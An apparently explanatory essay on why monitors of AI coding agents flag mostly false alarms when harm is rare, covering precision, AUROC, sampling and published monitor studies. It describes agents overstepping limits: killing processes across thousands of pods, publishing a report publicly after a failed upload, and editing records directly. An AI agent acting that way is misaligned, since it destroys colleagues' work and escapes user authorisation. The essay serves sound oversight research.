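The event, the threshold and the unit are all clear. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The 6.3 percent is the share of flagged sessions that contained serious harm, so it is a precision, and a base rate would need all sessions underneath it. Two more numbers would connect them:

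rate in all sessions = rate in flagged sessions × share of sessions flagged / share of harmful sessions flagged

The post doesn't say what share of manually approved sessions the pipeline flagged, or what share of the seriously harmful ones it caught. If it flagged 1 percent and caught 80 percent of the seriously harmful ones, about one in 1,270 manually approved sessions would be seriously harmful. If it flagged 0.1 percent and caught the same 80 percent, the rate would be about one in 12,700.

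The comparison between the two modes is more reliable, but it also depends on the pipeline. If the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, for example because a blocked attempt looked suspicious, those sessions would lower the auto-mode figure and make the gap look larger than it is.

Both figures also count harm that happened after a person or a classifier had a chance to stop it, whereas the base rate in the precision formula counts harmful actions the agent proposed. With the 17 percent miss rate Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, each harmful action that ran under auto mode would correspond to about six the agent attempted.

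### What a clean sample can rule out

A team could instead label a random sample of its own agent's actions. When harm is rare, the most likely result is a sample with no harm in it, but that does not show that the rate is zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have produced the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so after a clean sample

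highest rate still plausible ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a sample of 10,000 actions without harm is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the example detector's precision would be 2.6 percent, or one right flag in 38. A rate of one in a million is also compatible with the sample, and at that rate only about one flag in 11,000 would be right.

A team needs about 3,000 clean labels to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. Labeling 3 million at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work for one person.

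The rule assumes that actions are independent, but an agent that is wrong about a branch early in a session is likely to stay wrong. At 59 actions per session, 10,000 consecutive actions come from about 170 sessions, and 170 clean sessions rule out only per-session rates above about 1.8 percent. Taking a few actions from each of several thousand sessions gives more information for the same labelling work.

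Labels also need to be nearly perfect. If a labeller notices only half of the harm, the limit doubles to 6 / n. If the team uses a language model that wrongly marks one harmless action in a thousand as harmful, 3 million actions will yield about 3,000 false marks. If the true rate is one in a million, the same actions will include about three real cases. Somebody then has to check every marked action, which is the same problem the team had with the detector's flags.

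### Sampling risky actions more heavily

Most actions in a random sample are file listings, test runs and others that almost never do harm. A team can find more harm with the same effort by labelling a larger share of risky-looking actions, such as deletions, uploads and changes to permissions. It then has to correct for the imbalance by weighting each labelled action by the inverse of its chance of selection.

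Suppose a simple rule marks 10,000 of a million actions as risky. The team labels 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the remaining 990,000. It finds 40 harmful mispredictions in the first 5,000 and one in the second.

| | Actions | Labelled | Harm found | Weight | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| **Other** | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 41 | | 278 |

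The weighted rate is 278 in a million, or about one in 3,600. Without weights, the rate would seem to be 41 in 10,000, or one in 244, which is nearly fifteen times too high.

A single case among the ordinary actions accounts for most of the corrected estimate. Had the team missed it, the estimate would have been 80 in a million, but by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 590 more among the actions that looked safe. Sampling risky actions more heavily measures the harm in that group well but leaves the uncertainty about the other actions almost as large as before. Much of the harm from mistaken deletions that look like ordinary ones may be among those other actions.

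Weighting works only if every action had some chance of selection and the team knows that chance. The re-graded Claude Code sessions don't meet this condition, because sessions that the pipeline did not flag had no chance of selection. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluation. Such a search can collect examples for testing a detector, but a team would have to record how likely each item was to be picked to estimate a rate from it.

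Another way to see more harm is to make the model itself less safe. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated how often a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, shows rare harmful behaviours. They interpolated between it and a less safe variant, in which the behaviours are common, and report that this took 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. They did not test this on agents, but if the same reduction held there, 3 million runs would become 100,000.

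ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares several techniques on a simpler problem, estimating the chance that a particular rare token (a word or part of one) is a model's top choice for the next token. One technique, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then gives those results less weight, much as in the table above. These estimates apply to a specified mix of inputs. For an agent with shell access, the team would also need to know what users will ask for and what the agent will find on their servers, and the team can't learn that from a laboratory model.

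### Blocked actions hide their outcomes

Once a detector is running, harmful mispredictions are harder to count. If it blocks the deletion of a branch, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have destroyed a colleague's work. After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent took a safer route four times and asked the user three times, so the snapshot doesn't show what the denied actions would have done.

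Some blocked commands would almost certainly have done harm. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. Other cases are less clear. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. We can't tell from the command alone whether that would have done harm, because it depends on what was in the report.

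Counting only the harm that happened gives a rate that is far too low. Suppose the example detector blocks everything it flags and the true rate is one in a thousand. A team that looked only at the actions that ran would estimate the rate at one in 9,900, about a tenth of the true figure. If it used that estimate to predict precision, it would expect about 0.9 percent of flags to be right instead of 8.3 percent, and might switch off a detector that was preventing most of the harm.

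Several methods can partly show whether a blocked action would have caused harm. A reviewer can look up facts that the agent lacked, such as who last worked on the branch and whether another copy exists. A team can run the blocked command on a copy of the system, if the copy includes the shared parts. It can also let a small random share of flagged actions through and watch what happens, but only where any damage would be easy to undo, so this reveals least about the irreversible harm that the team most wants to measure. Records of users who overrode a block are easier to get, but they are a poor substitute for a random sample because users mostly override blocks that they believe are wrong.

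### Checking fewer actions

How low the base rate is depends partly on which actions the team has the detector check. If the team leaves out actions that are almost always harmless, a larger share of the remaining actions will be harmful. In the snapshot, OpenAI's sandbox leaves out 93 percent of actions in this way.

Suppose one action in a thousand is a harmful misprediction, and a rule exempts 90 percent of actions from checking, including 5 percent of the harmful mispredictions. Out of a million actions, the detector checks the remaining 100,000. These include 950 harmful mispredictions, so the base rate among checked actions rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 105. The detector flags 855 of the 950, or 90 percent.

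The effect on precision depends on which harmless actions the detector was flagging. If it still flags 1 percent of the remaining harmless actions, there are 991 false flags and precision rises from 8.3 to 46 percent. If instead the harmless actions that the rule exempts were file reads and listings that the detector had never flagged, all 9,990 false flags remain, the false-positive rate among checked actions is about 10 percent, and precision falls to 7.9 percent.

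| | Right flags | False flags | Precision | Harm not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All actions checked** | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 100 |
| **90% exempt, false-positive rate stays at 1%** | 855 | 991 | 46% | 145 |
| **90% exempt, no false flags removed** | 855 | 9,990 | 7.9% | 145 |

In the last row, the rule removes 45 right flags and no false ones. If the detector had never flagged any exempted action, the rule would leave the flags and the precision unchanged and would only save computing. An exemption raises precision when it removes a larger share of the false flags than of the right ones. Here it removes 5 percent of the right flags, so it has to remove more than 5 percent of the false flags to raise precision.

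Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. A reasonable detector already passes the actions that are easiest to exempt, and the remaining actions, such as deletions and uploads, look more like harm even when they are harmless. A team can find out where its own detector falls by counting how many past flags in its logs the proposed rule would have removed, and having people label a sample of them.

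An exemption can also keep much more than 5 percent of the harm from reaching the classifier. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had written rules to let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, including any that could delete a database. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because, Anthropic explained, the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

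### When the agent gets safer

The base rate also changes with the agent. Tang and colleagues found that developers' complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, though the mix of agents and users changed over the same period. A base rate estimated on last year's model may no longer apply, and if the new model is safer, an unchanged detector becomes less precise.

Suppose a new model lowers the rate of harmful mispredictions from one in 1,000 actions to one in 10,000, while the example detector's error rates stay the same. Precision drops from 8.3 to 0.9 percent. A team that tracked only precision would think its detector had broken, although the detector now misses 10 harmful mispredictions per million actions instead of 100. Reviewers would have almost as many flags to check, 10,089 instead of 10,890, but would find 90 harmful mispredictions among them instead of 900.

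## Why high test scores do not promise precise flags

A team choosing a detector usually knows the detector's test scores but not the base rate of harmful mispredictions for its own agent. These scores are most often accuracy, precision on a test set, and AUROC. All three can be above 95 percent even if nearly all of the detector's flags would be wrong at a base rate of one in a thousand.

### Accuracy when harm is rare

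Accuracy is the share of all actions that a detector correctly flags or correctly passes. If one action in a thousand is a harmful misprediction, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. The example detector, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate, classifies 989,910 of a million actions correctly, or 99.0 percent, which makes it less accurate than flagging nothing.

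To be more accurate than a detector that never flags anything, a detector must produce more right flags than false ones, which means its precision must be above 50 percent. Accuracy weights false flags and misses equally, but few teams would consider a false flag as bad as a miss that let an agent delete a database.

Accuracy also hardly changes when a detector gets worse at finding harm. If the example detector's sensitivity fell from 90 to 10 percent, its accuracy at a base rate of one in a thousand would fall from 98.99 to 98.91 percent.

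Zhao and colleagues found high accuracy but poor detection in the forecasts that predictive guardrails rely on. They used recorded runs from two safety benchmarks, one of digital workflows and one of simulated household tasks. A prediction model received the history up to some point, the agent's proposed action and a set of safety rules, and predicted whether a particular action would break a rule. That action was the proposed one at the first horizon, the next one at the second, and so on up to the sixth horizon in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks. The researchers checked each prediction against the rest of the recording.

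The tests covered seven models. In some conditions the model had the full rules for the task. In others it had only rules extracted from other runs or, for household tasks, general safety advice. The model either judged the target action directly or first wrote out what would happen in between.

For several models, recall of risky cases dropped sharply after the first horizon even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. When most actions are harmless, a model can stay accurate by calling nearly all of them safe. In some cases recall recovered at later horizons, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged actions directly. At the sixth horizon, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy but lower recall when it wrote out the intermediate steps than when it judged directly, so a developer who chose the more accurate method would have missed more risky cases.

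If a model misses a risk three actions ahead, a guardrail that checks every action can still catch it when the agent proposes the risky action. The labels also mark the action that breaks a rule, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell that the present action, such as changing the system's version of Python, will do damage later.

Sensitivity alone misleads in the other direction, because a detector that flags everything catches all harm. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when they reversed a guardrail's forecasts, so that it tended to hold back the actions it had predicted to be safe. The agent broke fewer rules because it could do very little. Its score for keeping to the rules rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

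### Precision on a balanced test set

Researchers need many harmful cases to measure sensitivity, so they often build test sets with about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. Suppose a detector has 95 percent precision on a set split evenly between the two. It produces 19 right flags for every false one, so it is 19 times as likely to flag a harmful case as a harmless one, which is a likelihood ratio of 19. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the odds that a flag is right are 19 to 999, and precision is 1.9 percent.

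The same conversion works between any two base rates, with each percentage expressed as odds:

odds that a flag is right in use = odds that a flag is right in the test × odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the test

In the test set of 100 actions described at the start, two flags in three were right and one action in five was harmful. The odds that a flagged action was harmful were therefore 2 to 1, compared with 1 to 4 for any action in the set. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 8. With the same ratio, if only one action in a thousand were harmful, the detector's precision would be 0.8 percent.

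| Precision on a balanced set | Likelihood ratio | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 90% | 9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 95% | 19 | 16% | 1.9% | 0.0019% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 9.0% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |

When harmful mispredictions occur one time in a thousand, flags from a detector that scores 99 percent are right one time in eleven, and flags from one that scores 99.9 percent are right half the time, though the difference between the scores looks negligible on a balanced test set. Rounding also matters, because a published 99 percent could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5 percent, which at the same rate means a precision between 6 and 17 percent.

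The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number, so it has the same weakness. The example detector's F1 score would be 0.94 on a balanced set and 0.15 at a base rate of one in a thousand.

### A precision of 55 percent without any information

Precision means little unless it is compared with the test's base rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how exact they were, how many targets they might cover, and whether they concerned a low-risk area or a shared one. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, and an action was unsafe if it touched anything else.

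The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each action with the list of authorised targets. A person labelled a random 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

| | Unsafe action | Safe action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| **Total** | 142 | 111 | 253 |

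Of the 49 actions that auto mode blocked, 27 were unsafe, so its precision was 55 percent. Blocking 49 actions at random would have done about as well, because 56 percent of all the actions were unsafe. Auto mode blocked 19.0 percent of the unsafe actions and 19.8 percent of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. A flag in this test therefore left the odds that an action was unsafe almost unchanged, whereas a flag from the example detector multiplies the odds of harm by 90, even though that detector's precision is only 8.3 percent.

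With so few flags, the test can't rule out a weak signal. If the actions were independent, the likelihood ratio could plausibly range from about 0.6 to 1.6. Even a ratio of 1.6 would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to only 1.6 in 1,000.

Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. Of those edits, 51 were unsafe. The agent made these edits partly because the test environment kept its records in project files. When it couldn't find the usual command, it edited the record directly. In the task of removing stored files, such edits made up 49 of the 78 unsafe actions that went through.

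Leaving the edits out does not change the result. The classifier checked the other 160 actions and blocked 27 of 91 unsafe ones (30 percent) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32 percent). In the branch clean-up task, the classifier checked every action and blocked 5 of 22 unsafe ones and 2 of 10 safe ones.

The edits do distort the figures for individual tasks. When the agent cancelled jobs, 71 percent of the blocked actions were unsafe, compared with 36 percent of all actions. But 40 of the safe actions in that task were file edits that the classifier never checked. Among the actions it did check, 64 percent were unsafe, which reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to seven.

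On real traffic, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of safe actions and missed 17 percent of overeager ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 207, and would give a precision of 17 percent at a base rate of one in a thousand. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts these figures, because their requests deliberately place authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Converting precision from one base rate to another assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, but here a different kind of request lowered the likelihood ratio from about 207 to about 1. Both kinds of request now go through auto mode by default, since terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

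### AUROC and the strictest thresholds

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one, so it doesn't change with the base rate and avoids the problem with measuring precision on a balanced set. But it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, and a team has to choose a threshold before the detector can flag anything.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. When harm is rare, only the strictest thresholds are usable, but those with a false-positive rate below 1 percent cover only one hundredth of the curve's width. A detector could score 1 percent of harmless actions above every harmful one and the other 99 percent below. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold with a false-positive rate below 1 percent would catch no harmful actions. At a base rate of one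 in a thousand, its precision would be at most 9.1 percent.

A more typical case is a detector whose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for harmful actions. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score does. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33.

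To flag only 1 percent of harmless actions, the team must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. This is also the centre of the harmful curve, so the detector catches half of the harmful actions. To flag only 0.1 percent of harmless actions, the team must raise the threshold to 3.09 standard deviations, and the detector then catches 22 percent of the harmful ones. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision is 4.8 percent at the first threshold and 18 percent at the second.

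| AUROC | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Sensitivity at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 2.9% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 4.8% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 7.7% | 58% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 8.9% | 90% | 47% |

With bell curves like these, the example detector would have an AUROC of about 0.995. It would need an AUROC of about 0.999 to have 90 percent sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

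Real scores need not follow bell curves, so the only way to know a detector's sensitivity at a strict threshold is to measure it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, did this for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The procedure was the same in each of four settings:

1. Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases.
2. A separate set of negative cases, in which the event to be predicted did not occur, determined the threshold. With 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of new negative cases would score above it. A second threshold allowed 10 percent.
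3. Gao fixed both thresholds and applied them to the test cases without further adjustment.

In two of the settings, the best monitors combined the probe with an analysis of the visible text. One predicted whether a user's message described a high-stakes situation, and the other whether a model was about to refuse a request.

| | High-stakes messages | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.957 | 0.935 |
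| **Detected, 5% limit** | 64% | 72% |
| **Actual false alarms, 5% limit** | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| **Detected, 10% limit** | 74% | 78% |
| **Actual false alarms, 10% limit** | 2.3% | 9.1% |

Gao had required 80 percent detection at both limits, and neither monitor reached it. Both still did better than they would have if their scores had followed bell curves. With the same AUROC and the same actual false alarm rates at the 5 percent limit, their detection rates would then have been about 48 and 57 percent. If both error rates carried over to a problem where one case in a thousand was positive, the precision of the two monitors would be about 9 and 3 percent.

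The result was the opposite in a third setting, where Gao predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5 percent limit it detected none of 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Each case was a group of ten attempts, so the two figures use different units, but a reader could not have guessed from the AUROC that the detection rate would be zero.

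A probe with a higher AUROC can even produce worse flags. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent limit it detected 81 percent of refusals instead of 78 percent and raised fewer false alarms. Gao calls this exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at the 5 percent limit detected far fewer refusals than before.

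### How many harmless cases a false-positive rate needs

In Gao's fourth setting, the monitor predicted whether a browser agent would fail its task. Its AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negative cases for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10 percent limit on the false-positive rate.

Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The detector's true false-positive rate is above some limit α only if all m cases happened to miss the top α share of harmless scores. As with the rule of three, the chance of that is (1 − α)^m, and keeping it at or below 5 percent requires

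m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

m is 29 for a 10 percent limit and 59 for a 5 percent limit. With 23 cases, there is a 9 percent chance that the true rate is above 10 percent, and the lowest limit they can support is about 12 percent. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate in the test was zero, but Gao does not count this as a success.

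The same formula gives the number of harmless cases that an existing detector must pass, without a single false flag, to support a claim about its false-positive rate:

| Claimed limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed, none flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a base rate of one in a thousand, the break-even false-positive rate, at which half the flags are right, is 0.09 percent. To show that the detector meets that rate, the team needs to test it on about 3,300 harmless cases without a false flag. At a base rate of one in a million, the team needs about 3.3 million harmless cases.

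These numbers are minimums. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05 percent comfortably meets a 0.1 percent limit, but it has only a 22 percent chance of raising no false flags in 2,995 cases. If it raises one, the team needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, and if it raises ten, about 17,000.

Published false-positive rates often rest on few cases. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, reports a rate of 0 percent after its system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 percent. At that rate, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity would have a precision of only 1.5 percent if one case in a thousand were harmful. The result also depends on a setting that bypasses one classifier for the types of action it tends to misjudge. With the classifier active for all types, the system blocked 18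 of the 50 legitimate actions.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a larger test, with no false positives in 10,000 samples, and calculates an upper limit of 0.038 percent on the false positive rate. At that limit and with 90 percent sensitivity, at least 70 percent of flags would be right if the base rate were one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the minimum would fall to about one flag in 430.

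Even a measured false-alarm rate can be unreliable if it rests on only a few false alarms. The 0.7 percent rate in Gao's high-stakes setting is consistent with two false alarms in about 300 messages. If so, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1 percent, which would lower precision at a base rate of one in a thousand from 9 percent to 3 percent. The detection rate is much more certain because it comes from nearly 200 detections.

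All of these limits assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the detector will be used on. Ten thousand samples generated from a few templates can contain far fewer than ten thousand different situations, as do consecutive actions from one session. In the setting with planted instructions, Gao had enough negative cases (100) to set a threshold for the 10 percent limit, but the probe's false alarm rate on the test cases was 18.7 percent. Gao calculates that a result this far off would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time if the two sets of cases came from the same source, so the sets evidently differed.

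The test equipment can also cause false flags. In the 10,000-sample test, a monitor for unusual behaviour had a high false-positive rate because it treats more than 60 requests a minute from one source as suspicious, and the equipment sent about 250 samples a second. A developer working at an ordinary pace would presumably not trigger it.

### Scores for predicting task failure

Uncertainty signals are usually scored by AUROC too, but for predicting a different event. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three signals on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests with a simulated user. Two were based on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, and the third was the model's stated confidence. The signals were used to predict whether the agent would succeed at the whole task. In three of the four combinations of model and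 subject area, the agent failed 48 to 55 percent of tasks, and in the fourth it failed 3.5 percent. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, at best a modest improvement on guessing.

Other studies also predict task outcomes, including Gao's study of a browser agent and Kaddour and colleagues' study of overconfident agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks. Lin and colleagues followed four models over up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in a task.

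Task failure is a practical choice for researchers because benchmarks already record it. Oh and colleagues examined 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that evaluate every turn. Some tasks take more than a hundred steps, and a person may need hours to understand the rules of one task before labelling anything.

Even a weak signal can have high precision for failures when failures are common. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tasks fail, and a detector flags 60 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes. It raises 400 flags, and 300 of them (75 percent) are right. Now suppose three of the 1,000 tasks do irreversible harm, which is close to the rate of one in 333 in the coding-agent example, and the detector also flags 60 percent of those. On average, fewer than two of the 400 flags are on a task with irreversible harm, so precision for harm is about 0.5 percent.

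The assumption that the detector flags harmful tasks at the same rate as other failures may be wrong, and an AUROC for task failure would not show this. The AUROC averages over all failed tasks, so if five of 500 failures are harmful, those five make up 1 percent of the average. Moving them from the top of the detector's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by at most 0.01.

A benchmark that checks only whether the task got done may also record a success when the agent did harm. The agent that deletes colleagues' branches leaves the repository tidy, as the programmer asked, and the agent that changes the system's version of Python gets the project running. But most failures, such as giving up or returning the wrong answer, do no harm beyond the wasted effort.

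Oh and colleagues point out that uncertainty can be high when nothing is wrong. An agent may be uncertain because it doesn't know what to do or because several actions would work equally well, and the signal looks the same in both cases. An agent choosing between two harmless ways of listing branches could therefore trigger a flag. Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee success either. In one subject area of their test, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed tasks than of successful ones. Oh and colleagues call for evaluations that go beyond predicting task failure.

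*The Agent Knew* (2026) comes closer to predicting harm, because it predicts unauthorised actions from an agent's internal activity. Its detector has to distinguish an unauthorised action from the same action when the user has permitted it. AUROC was 0.90 when the training data covered every family of scenarios and 0.81 on unseen families. If the scores followed equal bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch 14 percent of unauthorised actions at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If one action in a thousand were unauthorised, only 1.4 percent of its flags would be right. The method also depends on the agent's internal activity differing when an action is unauthorised, and it may not differ when the agent believes a colleague's branch is its own.

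## How base-rate neglect misleads designers of oversight

Base-rate neglect means judging how likely something is from the evidence in the case at hand, while ignoring how common it is in general. A designer of oversight who makes this mistake judges the chance that a flagged action is harmful from the detector's quality alone. With the example detector (90 percent sensitivity, 1 percent false positives), the designer expects about nine flags in ten to be right, but if one action in a thousand is harmful, only about one flag in twelve is right.

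### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a panel had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer or a lawyer. One of the men, Jack, spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

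By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds that a man was an engineer should have been 5.4 times the first group's, whatever his description. If the first group gave a man a 50 percent chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him 84 percent. On average, the first group answered 50 percent and the second answered 55 percent.

The participants did know how to use a base rate. When they knew nothing about a man, they answered with the base rate, 30 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other. But when they read a description written to contain no clue to the man's profession, they ignored the base rate, and the median answer was 50 percent in both groups.

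Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people neglect base rates because they judge by resemblance. In another of their experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather mechanical student, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95 percent ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had almost three times as many students. The sketch was said to be based on personality tests, and the psychology students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23 percent of the time.

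The witness in Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem is like a detector. In a city where 85 percent of cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, the witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was blue. The witness identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was blue at about 80 percent, according to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, but the right answer is 41 percent. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones, so only 12 of the 29 cabs called blue would be blue.

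### Doctors and rare diseases

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked faculty, staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the test catches every case, a thousand people produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 percent. According to *If doctors don’t understand health statistics, how can they possibly properly counsel patients?* (2021), 82 percent of those asked got it wrong.

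Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, asked a similar question in Boston. Of the 61 respondents, 14 answered correctly and 27 answered 95 percent, according to the results quoted in Greenspun's (2015) blog post of the same name. The 95 percent figure is the share of healthy people who test negative, not the share of positive results that are right.

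Other medical workers have made similar mistakes. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive screening mammogram at 70 to 80 percent, when it was 7.8 percent. It also cites research in which half of the AIDS counsellors studied told low-risk clients that a positive test made infection absolutely certain.

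### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued that much of the difficulty comes from the format of the numbers. They gave people the mammogram problem in two forms. In percentages, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, 80 percent of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6 percent of those without it. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. People answered 16 percent of such problems correctly with percentages and 46 percent with counts.

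Counts make the calculation shorter because they already include the base rate. A reader only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95. This works only if the counts all come from one population. "The detector flags 900 of every 1,000 harmful actions and 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones" uses whole numbers but leaves out the base rate, just as percentages do. A designer can show colleagues the problem by starting with a million actions and stating how many are harmful, how many of those the detector flags, and how many harmless ones it also flags.

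Later studies found that counts helped, but most people still got the answer wrong. In a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 9,611 participants, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that 4 percent of people solved such problems when given percentages and 24 percent when given counts. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015) compared 19 problems and found fewer correct answers when the base rate was lower or the false-positive rate was higher. People may therefore do worse when harm occurs in only one in a thousand cases.

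The benefit of counts also depends on the reader and the scoring. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found in a study of 342 students that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Pighin et al. (2016) criticised a study that reported a high success rate with counts, because its loose scoring would have accepted answers produced by common mistakes, such as giving the number of true positives out of everyone tested.

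Counts may also be easier to use than odds and likelihood ratios. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36.2 percent correctly worked out the precision of a positive test from counts and 21.6 percent from odds. The difference did not appear among the psychology students. Odds are convenient for a designer who already knows the method, but counts are probably better in a report for managers or reviewers.

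### How general the neglect is

Koehler (1996) objected that the evidence did not support the broad claim that people ignore base rates. Even in the engineer and lawyer experiment, the base rate had a small effect. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued in *Presentation and Content* that the experiment depends on whether people understand that the descriptions were a random sample. If they don't, they may not see the task as updating a probability.

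Critics also question how well textbook problems represent ordinary life. The problems give the base rate as a number, separate from the evidence about the case. Outside the laboratory, people often learn from experience how often two things occur together. Adults, children and some animals do much better in experiments that let them learn this way.

This criticism applies more to reviewers than to designers. A reviewer who checks hundreds of flags and learns how each one turned out will soon notice that most are false. A designer has to choose the threshold and the size of the review team before anyone has that experience. Designers usually work from a page of test scores, which is much like solving a textbook problem.

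The studies of people described so far tested students and medical workers, not designers of oversight for AI agents, so the evidence that designers neglect base rates comes from other groups. It may not carry over well, because designers can take their time and look up the formula, and some researchers who test agent monitors already calculate precision from the base rate. But doctors work with test results all the time and still get this wrong. Designers also rarely know the base rate, so unlike the participants in these experiments, they have no number in front of them to remind them of it.

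### Language models as judges

Many detectors are language models, and designers may ask a language model to interpret a detector's results. Earlier models were also prone to base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such biases, cites a 2024 study that found GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans did.

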